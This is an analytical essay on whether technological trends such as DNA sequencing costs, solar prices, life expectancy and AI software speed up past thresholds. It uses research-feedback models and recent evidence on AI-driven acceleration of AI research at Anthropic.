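Atom-scale devices in silicon have come further. The National Research Council describes the method used to make most of them. A needle removes chosen atoms from a one-atom-thick layer of hydrogen on the silicon, and other chemicals then react only in the gaps. The hydrogen pattern is stable at room temperature. By 2004 a group in Australia had used this method to put single phosphorus atoms into silicon. In 2012 the same group built a transistor around one phosphorus atom, placed within one lattice site of its planned position. Silicon Quantum Computing, the company that grew out of this work, published a processor in December 2025 with eleven quantum bits, based on nine phosphorus atoms and two electrons. Such a device can be worth making because a few atoms in the right places do something useful,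 but it does not help anyone produce even a gram of material with atomic precision.

Mechanosynthesis is still limited to single reactions. Laboratories can pull a hydrogen atom off a surface or push a small group of atoms onto it, and the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies is trying to develop such steps into a method for building three-dimensional structures. Nobody has reported a machine that builds even one of its own working parts this way, let alone one that does so thousands of times a second.

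Assembly with DNA and proteins has the opposite strengths. A bacterial ribosome adds roughly 20 amino acids per second and gets about one in several thousand wrong. That is slow for one machine, but a test tube of cells contains an enormous number of ribosomes. In DNA origami, a method from 2006, about 200 short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape about 100 nanometres across. Trillions of copies can form at once, though a trillion weigh only about eight micrograms. In measurements from 2018, a given short strand was present in 48% to 95% of the structures, depending on its position. Protein design has become much more reliable since then, partly thanks to AI, and earned David Baker a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But these products are mostly soft materials that form in water, the limit Smalley described.

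Drexler's 2003 plan combined the two approaches. Self-assembly would produce simple molecular machines that work in a liquid, those machines would give limited control over where molecules react, and each generation would help build a more capable one. If development follows that path, the first machines to make their own parts will probably be slow and unreliable and need many components from outside. Their doubling time might fall from years to weeks and then to hours over a long series of improvements, with no single day when manufacturing breaks from its old trend.

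## What happened when other exponential trends crossed a threshold?

Nobody can yet check whether self-copying machines would break the old trend in manufacturing. DNA sequencing and solar power are easier to test because both got cheaper for decades and each passed a price that people had singled out beforehand. Life expectancy is a third candidate, since Aubrey de Grey expects it to pass a threshold too. In each case, the trend might speed up at the threshold, or it might continue unchanged while the technology spreads.

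### DNA sequencing

Since 2001, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government body, has tracked what its sequencing centres spend on reading DNA. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the cost of sequencing one human genome up to May 2022. The halving times below follow from their figures.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
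|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,700 | $4,200 | 4 years |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,400 | $560 | About 5 years |

The measured trend in DNA sequencing costs did break, and the decline sped up rather than slowing as usual. The cost fell in every quarter of the four years after October 2007. This happened because the sequencing centres had switched to a different kind of machine, not because the price had reached a particular level. The older method, Sanger sequencing, read pieces of DNA 500 to 600 letters long in thin tubes. The new machines read pieces of only 75 to 150 letters, but they spread a great many of them over a glass surface and photographed the coloured tags on all of them at once.

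Some of the suddenness comes from when NHGRI added the new machines to its curve. It was already collecting data on them before 2008 but left them out until January of that year. The new machines also read DNA in shorter pieces, which are harder to put in order, so NHGRI assumed that each position had to be read 30 times instead of 6. The cost of raw data therefore fell more than 4,000-fold in those four years, while the cost of a genome fell about 900-fold. Laboratories could place the short pieces by comparing them with the genome that the Human Genome Project had already assembled, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the $1,000 genome is really a "$1000 alignment". The working draft of the project's genome alone cost about $300 million.

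The second sudden fall cut the price to a third within one quarter of 2015. It happened because Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, began selling a system that used much the same chemistry on many instruments in parallel.

The famous threshold was $1,000, a target that NHGRI had set for a programme to develop better machines. The cost in NHGRI's series first dropped below that figure in 2019. Over the next two and a half years it went from $989 to $562, with quarterly values fluctuating between $454 and $942, a far less steep fall than in 2008. Progress may have picked up since then. In October 2026 the manufacturer Ultima Genomics (2026) announced supplies that allow a $60 genome. That figure probably isn't comparable with NHGRI's, because NHGRI's *Cost Categories* include labour, overheads and a share of the equipment, and a vendor's headline price need not. If it were comparable,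 the cost would have halved every 16 months since 2022, slightly faster than before 2007.

Cheaper sequencing greatly changed research but had less effect on medicine. NHGRI could fund studies with tens or hundreds of thousands of participants, which would have been impractical at $7 million per genome. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023), doctors still used sequencing mainly for certain cancer patients and people with undiagnosed illnesses, and interpretation and counselling often added several thousand dollars to the bill. If those services cost $3,000, cutting the price of sequencing from $600 to $60 would lower the total by only 15%. NHGRI's series excludes these services, so diagnosis could remain expensive even if the sequencing cost it tracks fell to zero.

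### Solar power and Wright's law

Solar modules cost about $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s, after adjusting for inflation, and about 40 cents in 2019. Over the same period, the world's installed capacity doubled about 21 times, from a fraction of a megawatt to nearly 600 gigawatts, and the price fell by a little under a quarter with each doubling.

Theodore Wright described this pattern in 1936 for aeroplanes. Wright's law gives the cost *c* of one unit as

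c = B·x^(−w)

where *x* is the total number of units produced so far, *B* is a constant and *w* measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of *x* lowers the cost by the fraction 1 − 2^(−w). For the solar figures above, *w* is about 0.38.

This formula doesn't include time, so the cost falls exponentially over time only if cumulative output grows exponentially. If cumulative output doubles every *D* years, the cost halves every *D*/*w* years. For solar modules, the price halves about every five years if output doubles every two years, and about every eight if it doubles every three. If factories made the same number of modules each year, each doubling of the total would take twice as long as the one before, and the cost would no longer fall exponentially over time, even though engineers still learned as much from each doubling.

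In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the plant, and large solar plants produced electricity for about two thirds of the home price. On those numbers, large solar plants would become cheaper than coal in about 2018 and home systems in about 2022. But the forecast range for 2020 was 3 to 12 cents, and a factor of two in cost moves these dates by about six years in either direction.

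The forecast was roughly right. Towards the end of the 2010s, large solar plants in sunny countries began to undercut new coal and gas plants. But there was no single day when solar became cheaper, because the comparison depends on sunshine, interest rates, fuel prices, the time of day and whether the buyer is a utility or a household. The forecast also left out the cost of storing electricity for the night.

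The growth rate of solar capacity did not jump at the crossing. World capacity doubled about every two years between 2000 and 2018 and about every three years from then until 2024, though yearly additions still rose from about 100 gigawatts to more than 400 over the later period. By Wright's law, slower doubling should also slow the fall in price. Module prices roughly halved in 2023, but Chinese factories were then making more panels than they could sell, so that drop is weak evidence about the long-run trend.

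### The test on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law with the general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time regardless of how much people produce. They used 10 to 39 years of annual data for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer.

Nagy and colleagues also tested four other formulas. Goddard's makes cost depend on the current year's production, so only the scale of the factories matters. Another is Wright's law with a one-year delay, and the last two combine simpler laws. For each technology, they picked a past year, fitted each formula only to data from before then, and measured how far its forecasts missed the later costs.

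Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as scale. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly ahead. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

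The two laws nearly tied for a reason Devendra Sahal had suggested in 1979. They agree as long as output grows exponentially. Output grew at least roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 cases, so the data could not separate the two laws. Separating them would take more technologies whose output suddenly grew faster or slower than the database contained.

The sequencing centres look like such a case. Their cumulative output doubled every 14 months up to October 2007, every 5 months for the next four years, and every 21 months from then until late 2020. The cost of raw data fell by about 40%, 58% and 40% per doubling in the three periods. So the cost trend sped up and slowed down with output, as Wright's law predicts, and most of the slowdown after 2011 disappears if we measure the fall in cost per doubling of output instead of per year.

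However, a centre with a fixed budget doubles its yearly output whenever the cost halves. Its figures will show costs falling by 50% per doubling even if nobody learns anything from the work, because the lower cost causes the extra output. NHGRI's sequencing budget was not fixed, but it varied only a few-fold after 2001, while costs fell by a factor of more than 100,000. The figures of 40% and 58% are suspiciously close to the 50% that a fixed budget would give. Solar power is better evidence that output drives cost, since governments paid for panels long before the panels could compete.

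A few fast years don't necessarily mean that a trend has changed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with drift, so each year's change is the average improvement plus a random surprise. Forecast errors behaved much as this model predicts. In a random walk, a lucky year lowers the cost permanently but doesn't make later improvement any faster on average. Some apparent breaks in a trend should therefore occur by chance. The sequencing break was too large and has too clear a cause to be explained this way, but chance may be enough to explain a smaller bend in a noisy series.

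### Life expectancy and the Methuselarity

De Grey's threshold, which he also calls longevity escape velocity, is the point at which remaining life expectancy rises by at least one year per year, so that people have as many years left after a year as they did before. In *The Singularity and the Methuselarity*, an essay in a 2009 collection by Renata Bushko, he describes it as medicine improving fast enough that people's risk of dying from age-related causes no longer rises as they get older.

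This threshold is on a rate of improvement, which may never reach one year per year however long the improvement lasts, whereas a price that keeps falling exponentially will eventually reach any positive level.

Among adults, the yearly risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age, so in a rough model the risk at age *x* is a·exp(b·x), with *b* equal to 0.087. Suppose that progress lowers the risk at every age by the same percentage each year, so that it shrinks as exp(−ρ·t). Life expectancy then rises by about ρ/b years per year. If death rates fall by 2.2% a year, the gain is a steady quarter of a year per year, so an exponential fall in death rates produces a linear rise in life expectancy. For an individual who is ageing at the same time, the risk changes as exp((b − ρ)·t), which stops rising only when ρ reaches *b*. To reach that threshold, death rates would have to fall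 by more than 8% every year.

The historical rise in life expectancy is also a quarter of a year per year. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that life expectancy at birth in the leading country had risen at this pace for 160 years, and that experts who announced a ceiling had repeatedly been wrong. A steady rise from 45 to 85 years means the yearly gain shrank from 0.56% to 0.29%. Life expectancy was therefore never an exponential trend, and it doesn't satisfy the first premise of the argument for many singularities. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply from the French demographic institute INED, disputes even the linear trend, on the grounds that the pace has varied and that the fight against heart disease brought slower gains than the earlier fight against infections.

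According to *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States*, life expectancy rose by 1.0 to 1.1 years per calendar year in Rwanda, Malawi and Burundi over two decades. These countries started from a low level, and saving children and young adults raises life expectancy at birth very quickly. It can therefore rise by a year per year while people still age as before. De Grey's threshold requires a continuing gain in the years that older people have left.

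Recent studies of rich countries mostly find slower gains. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) grouped people in 23 countries by year of birth. In the leading country, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. This is faster than Oeppen and Vaupel's figure because people born in a given year also benefit from progress later in their lives. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year.

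Such forecasts could be too pessimistic, since some of the methods underestimate gains in life expectancy when tested on people born between 1919 and 1938. But in Switzerland, which Andrade and colleagues examined in detail, 70% of the slowdown came from ages under 20, for which deaths are already recorded. Few Swiss children die now, so there is little left to gain at those ages. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain would be 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 for the earlier group.

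Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful picture in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, which covers 450 regions of Western Europe. The average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 101 days in the 1990s to 65 in the 2010s for men, and from 72 days to 40 for women. In the leading tenth of regions it fell much less, from 90 days to 77 for men and from 60 to 44 for women. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that further progress is possible, and their data show no sign of a hard ceiling. But escape velocity requires a gain of 365 days a year, and even men in the leading regions gained only about a fifth of that, and their gains were shrinking.

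De Grey could answer that these figures are irrelevant because they record the results of vaccines, clean water and heart drugs. He is counting on therapies that repair the damage of ageing, and those barely exist. In *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) he endorsed the bioethicist Leon Kass's view that modest successes in science often lead to advances far beyond what anyone expected. The answer is fair, since a trend can't rule out a technology that played no part in it. But for the same reason, the trend doesn't support the Methuselarity or show when it might happen.

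De Grey writes in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007) that escape velocity "is not very fast". The first therapies need only give middle-aged people about 30 extra years, which leaves researchers three decades to find better ones. He argues that the rate of improvement needed to keep people's risk from rising will then decline. The Methuselarity would change human life as much as any event in this debate, but progress could slow down after it.

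### What three cases can support

| Trend | Threshold | Date of crossing | The trend afterwards | The world afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | $1,000 per genome | 2019 | No break like that of 2008 | Far larger studies, modest change in routine care |
| Solar power | Cheaper than new coal or gas plants | Late 2010s in sunny places, later elsewhere | Capacity doubled more slowly than before | Solar became a leading source of new generating capacity |
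| Life expectancy | One extra year per year | Not crossed | Gains in rich countries are slowing | |

In the two cases where a technology crossed a threshold, it spread, but its trend did not clearly speed up. This is weak evidence, because even if half of all technologies sped up on crossing a threshold, a sample of two would contain no speed-up one time in four. The two cases are also famous successes rather than a random sample. Nagy and colleagues' broader sample of 62 technologies shows a strong tendency towards constant growth rates, but none of its series is longer than 39 years, and the study did not look for thresholds.

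The 2008 break in DNA sequencing is a good example for the view that separate trends have separate singularities, because progress abruptly sped up at a date unrelated to breaks in other fields. But the fast phase lasted four years, and progress afterward was slower than it had been before the break. If that counts as a singularity, there have probably been many, and most people didn't notice them. The break also came from a new method, so extending the old curve would not have predicted it.

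The defender could also say that $1,000 was just a round number and that the thresholds that matter still lie ahead. Perhaps sequencing will transform medicine once interpretation is cheap too, and solar power will transform industry once panels and batteries together cost less than coal power at night. Both are plausible, but the defender should name the price in advance and say how much the trend will speed up after reaching it. Otherwise, whenever a trend crosses a threshold without speeding up, the defender can say it was the wrong threshold.

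## Which technologies speed up their own progress?

When sequencing centres switched to a new method, the cost of reading DNA fell very fast for four years and then more slowly than before. A trend can keep accelerating without repeated breakthroughs like this only if progress in the technology speeds up its own further progress. Nearly every technology has some feedback of this kind. Engineers use computers to design computers, and steelworks use equipment made of steel. But new ideas also tend to get harder to find, and a trend accelerates by itself only if the feedback outweighs this.

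### The feedback condition

Economists who study research often describe a technology's growth with a formula like this one:

growth rate of A = c·R^p·A^(−b)

*A* is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, *R* is the research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *p* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If *p* = 0.6, doubling the research effort raises the growth rate by 52%. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. If *b* = 0.5, doubling the level of the technology lowers the growth rate by 29%.

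If research effort stays constant, the technology's growth rate falls toward zero. If effort grows exponentially, the technology's growth rate settles at p/b times the growth rate of the effort, where the two influences cancel out. Exponentially growing research effort is therefore enough to produce a steady exponential trend such as Moore's law, even without feedback.

If the technology supplies its own researchers, *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(p − b), which rises as *A* grows only if p/b is above 1. The three cases below all start with a doubling time of about two years.

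| p | b | p/b | Each doubling takes | Size after 5 years | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.7% less time than the one before | 6.7 | 135,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | The same time | 5.7 | 1,024 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.2% more time than the one before | 4.9 | 194 |

The top row shows hyperbolic growth with *e* = 0.1, which would reach infinity in about 29 years by the formula for *T*. After five years, the three technologies are still so close that they would be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

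Most technologies supply only part of the effort that goes into improving them. If research effort *R* grows in proportion to A^s, the condition for accelerating growth becomes s·p/b > 1. The feedback strength *s* is 0 if progress adds nothing to research effort and 1 if effort doubles whenever *A* does. With p/b = 1.2, growth accelerates only if *s* is above 0.83.

The constant *c* does not appear in the condition, so better organisation can make research faster without making it accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same result with a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one in epidemiology. Improvements compound while the number is above 1, but growing difficulty can later push it below 1 and end the acceleration. This change need not happen at any particular level of capability, so nobody could find it by extrapolating a capability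 curve to some threshold.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an early version of this argument in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He imagined a community of machine researchers that takes four years to double its speed. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one, and the series 4 + 2 + 1 + … adds up to eight years. Solomonoff called the end of the series the "infinity point". When *s* is 1, the doubling time halves with every doubling only if p − b = 1. This is true, for example, if twice as many researchers always make twice as much progress and ideas never get harder to find. These assumptions are much more generous than those in the top row of the table.

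Population growth can also be part of the feedback loop. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which better technology supports a larger population, and a larger population has more ideas. This model also assumes that ideas do not get harder to find, so population grows hyperbolically, as in von Foerster's formula. In the twentieth century, however, technology kept improving but fertility fell, so progress no longer produced extra people at the old rate. This weakened the feedback, even though inventors had not run out of ideas.

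### Do harder ideas rule out a singularity?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are shrewder and live deeper. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet crop yields grew more slowly.

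Thorstad's main example is Moore's law. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which estimates that semiconductor research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at about the same rate because the industry put roughly eighteen times as much effort into research.

This is strong evidence that *b* is above zero, but the feedback condition depends on *p*/*b*. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled about four times, so *p*/*b* is about 5. On this rough estimate, chips would have improved ever faster if they had supplied the research effort themselves, even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

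The estimate assumes that all progress came from the industry's own research, including advances that came from optics and chemistry. It also covers decades when transistors could still shrink. Imec's plans for the next twelve years imply that density will double about every seven years. If research effort keeps doubling every ten years, as it did on average from 1971 to 2014, p/b will be only about 1.5.

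Thorstad also disputes two philosophers' arguments for a singularity, which Riley Harris summarises. David Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which comes close to assuming the feedback condition. Thorstad answers that Chalmers's example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, could show at most that the assumption holds at one point, but a singularity requires it to hold over a long stretch of growth. Nick Bostrom argued that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, which would make *b* zero, but Bloom and colleagues' figures contradict this.

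Commenters on Harris's summary reply that standard models of economic growth produce hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed in 2023 that this happens if AI can do most human work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. One answer is that Thorstad called a singularity an extraordinary claim and asked its defenders for strong evidence, but never called diminishing returns decisive. Another is that growth could rise to ten times today's rate and could then stay constant instead of continuing to accelerate.

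The models show that Thorstad's examples cannot rule out a singularity. They don't determine whether AI can take over enough of the work, so researchers have to measure that separately for each technology.

### Which loops are closed?

We can call a technology's feedback loop closed if its progress supplies everything needed for the next round, and open if it supplies almost nothing. None of the six technologies below has a closed loop.

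| Technology | What progress contributes to further progress | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | AI writes code, runs experiments and suggests ideas | Partly closed, and closing |
| Chip design | Better chips run better design software and more AI | Partly closed |
| Chip production | More chips run more AI, and sales pay for factories | Partly closed, with delays of years |
| Robots making robots | Robots do some of the work in robot factories | Partly closed |
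| DNA sequencing | Cheap sequencing helps biologists, but does little for the people who build the machines | Open |
| Solar power | Cheap panels sell better, and factories learn from making more of them | Open for research, partly closed through sales |

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill combine the first three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In a *software* explosion, AI improves only AI software. In an *AI-technology* explosion, it also improves chip design. In a *full-stack* explosion, AI and robots also take over chip production, including building the factories. The software loop is the fastest because a better algorithm can run on existing machines, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build. If better software alone does not lead to accelerating growth, the wider loops still might, though more slowly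 at first.

If p/b were still at its historical value of 5, chip design could accelerate with weak feedback. *s* would only have to exceed 0.2, which means that each doubling of chip performance would have to raise research effort by about 15%. But p/b has probably fallen a long way, and with a value of 1.5 each doubling would have to raise effort by almost 60%.

Robots that make robots would multiply like Drexler's self-copying machines, exponentially but with a constant doubling time. The doubling time shrinks only if each generation works faster than the last and production no longer needs human labor. If robots did 80% of the work infinitely fast and a fixed number of people did the rest, production could rise only fivefold.

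In solar power, the loop runs through customers. Lower prices raise sales, and by Wright's law more cumulative output lowers the price. Let η be the percentage by which yearly sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Since the cost is B·x^(−w), cumulative output *x* then grows as

dx/dt = k·x^(w·η)

and its growth is superexponential only if w·η is above 1. With the value of 0.38 for *w* from the price history of solar modules, η would have to be above 2.6. The doubling time of world capacity has lengthened since 2018, so the loop has apparently been too weak, although changing subsidies affected sales as well. In DNA sequencing, where the cost of raw data fell by about 40% per doubling outside the fast years, η would have to be above 1.4. Even then, growth would accelerate only until customers had all the panels or genomes they wanted.

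### How strong is the loop in AI software?

People call the loop in AI software "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about what that means. In a note published by METR (2026), its researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that some people apply the term to any feedback at all and others only to AI that develops itself without human help. They prefer to ask whether progress would keep accelerating if computing power and the number of human researchers stayed constant.

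In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to answer this question with the feedback condition. They use algorithmic efficiency for *A*. If it triples, developers can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. They estimate p/b by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which consists of staff, computing power for experiments, and AI assistants. Efficiency and research effort have each grown roughly threefold a year, so p/b is about 1. AI software would therefore be right on the boundary if AI supplied research effort in full proportion to its own progress.

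Estimating *s* takes two steps: measuring how much greater efficiency improves a model, and how much a better model increases research effort. Comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power suggests that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For research effort to double as well, each point would have to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported being four times as productive with a recent model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but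 is probably getting stronger.

Their figure of 15% depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates differ widely. The table shows the same calculation for four of these estimates. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | p/b | Extra research effort needed per point |
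|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would already be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high, and productive staff are only one part of research effort, which also takes computing. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside final training runs. If total effort has only doubled, the gain is 4% per point, which is too little in every row. The calculation is therefore most useful for showing which measurements matter, and AI companies have published few of them.

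The futurist Ramez Naam also thinks the loop is too weak. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' main figures. The two estimates support very different expectations, because a loop that falls short by a factor of 1.7 might become strong enough within a few generations of models.

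Naam offers further reasons for doubt. By September 2026, OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research. He expected each gain in capability to buy a smaller speed-up than the one before, and faster progress to require exponentially more computing power and money. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he adds that running many copies of a model solves more problems at once but does much less to solve harder ones. In the formula, that would mean a small *p* for extra copies. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

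The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes for the opposing view, points out that AI has quickly overtaken people on tasks where a computer can check the answers, and he thinks much of AI research is this kind of task. He expects one automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, partly because it never stops. Davidson's argument relies more on the number of researchers. He told Transformer, for *When AI starts writing itself*, that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers drive today's biggest innovations, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of automated ones. He thinks capabilities might then grow a thousandfold in a year.

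Suppose Patel's figure translates into a single 50-fold rise in research effort, and effort then stays constant. With p = 0.6 and b = 0.5, a technology that had been doubling every two years would at first grow more than ten times as fast. Growth would slow to its old rate after about five years, when the technology would be roughly 110 times better. At the old pace, that improvement would have taken more than thirteen years. With p = 0.4, growth would start almost five times as fast, and the technology would improve 23-fold before returning to its old rate. A technology's progress can therefore speed up abruptly even when feedback is too weak to sustain the faster pace.

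Cunningham and colleagues describe two other ways in which a growth spurt could end. Some parts of AI software are close to their limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Other parts may be hard for AI to improve. If two processes each account for half of a model's training cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. AI might also become much better at tasks with checkable answers, including parts of its own development, while its judgement and broader abilities improve more slowly. The loop in AI software would then accelerate without a comparable change in the rest of the economy.

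### AI research in 2026

Most of the evidence on AI doing AI research comes from AI companies themselves. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding assistant, and that each person's code output has grown eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

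An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the company's median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI also said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Such heavy use suggests that researchers find AI useful, but these figures, like counts of lines of code, do not show how much faster their research has become.

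In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a factor above 2 plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

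The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

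METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result depends on the unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. This may explain why Naam saw no acceleration in September and why Epoch's index of the best public models has risen so steadily.

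Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and efficiency threefold. Together, these should add about 17 points a year to the index, close to the 15 that Epoch measured. By a rough calculation, efficiency would have to improve about 31-fold a year for the total to rise 1.9 times as fast while compute grows at its old rate. The evidence is too uncertain to support such a precise number. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and that the 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. At 1.4, efficiency would have to improve between eight- and ninefold a year.

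METR's staff surveys are harder to interpret. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Employees may have overestimated their gains or spent much of the saved time waiting for experiments. Progress may also lag behind productivity. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised a similar Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people struggle to judge such gains accurately.

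Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and that he agreed with many of its conclusions. He promised an analysis by Anthropic in the coming weeks.

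METR's result is the strongest sign so far that feedback has changed a technology's growth rate, but it does not show that the feedback condition holds. A much better research tool can double the pace once, after which progress slows again as the problems get harder. Anthropic also kept adding computing power during the year, so nobody knows what would have happened with constant resources. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

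### The candidates

AI software is the strongest candidate for a singularity of its own. Its feedback loop is fast, AI is taking over more of the research, and most of the estimates above put p/b close to or above 1. It is also the only one of the six technologies with direct evidence that feedback has recently sped up progress. With p/b so close to 1, a burst of faster progress could still fade after a few years.

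Chip design and chip production are weaker candidates. Their historical p/b is high, but less room for improvement remains, and stronger feedback would have to come mainly from AI and robots. If robots replaced nearly all the human work in making robots, growth could shift sharply to a faster exponential, but further acceleration would require better robots as well as more of them. Solar power and DNA sequencing are not candidates on present evidence. Both may keep improving exponentially for years, but neither contributes much to its own improvement.

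## Would several trends break together or separately?

If AI software breaks from its old trend, other technologies could break from theirs at the same time, speed up years later or continue as before. Which of these happens depends on coupling, which is how much progress in one technology changes the rate of progress in another.

### Trends that speed each other up

Two hyperbolic trends that don't influence each other can become infinite at different times. For example, if dx/dt = x²/10 and dy/dt = y²/20, with time in years and both starting at 1, then *x* becomes infinite after 10 years, when *y* has only doubled, and *y* becomes infinite after 20.

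Now let each trend set the growth rate of the other:

dx/dt = x·y and dy/dt = x·y

If *y* were held constant at 1, *x* would grow exponentially, and so would *y* if *x* were held constant. But if both start at 1 and grow together, they stay equal, so each follows dx/dt = x² and becomes infinite at t = 1. Coupling therefore produces a shared singularity even though neither trend would have one alone.

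The two trends can become infinite together without being evenly matched. If *y* starts at 0.1 instead of 1, both become infinite at t = 2.56. If both start at 1 but the other trend speeds up *y* only a hundredth as much as *y* speeds it up, both become infinite at t = 4.65.

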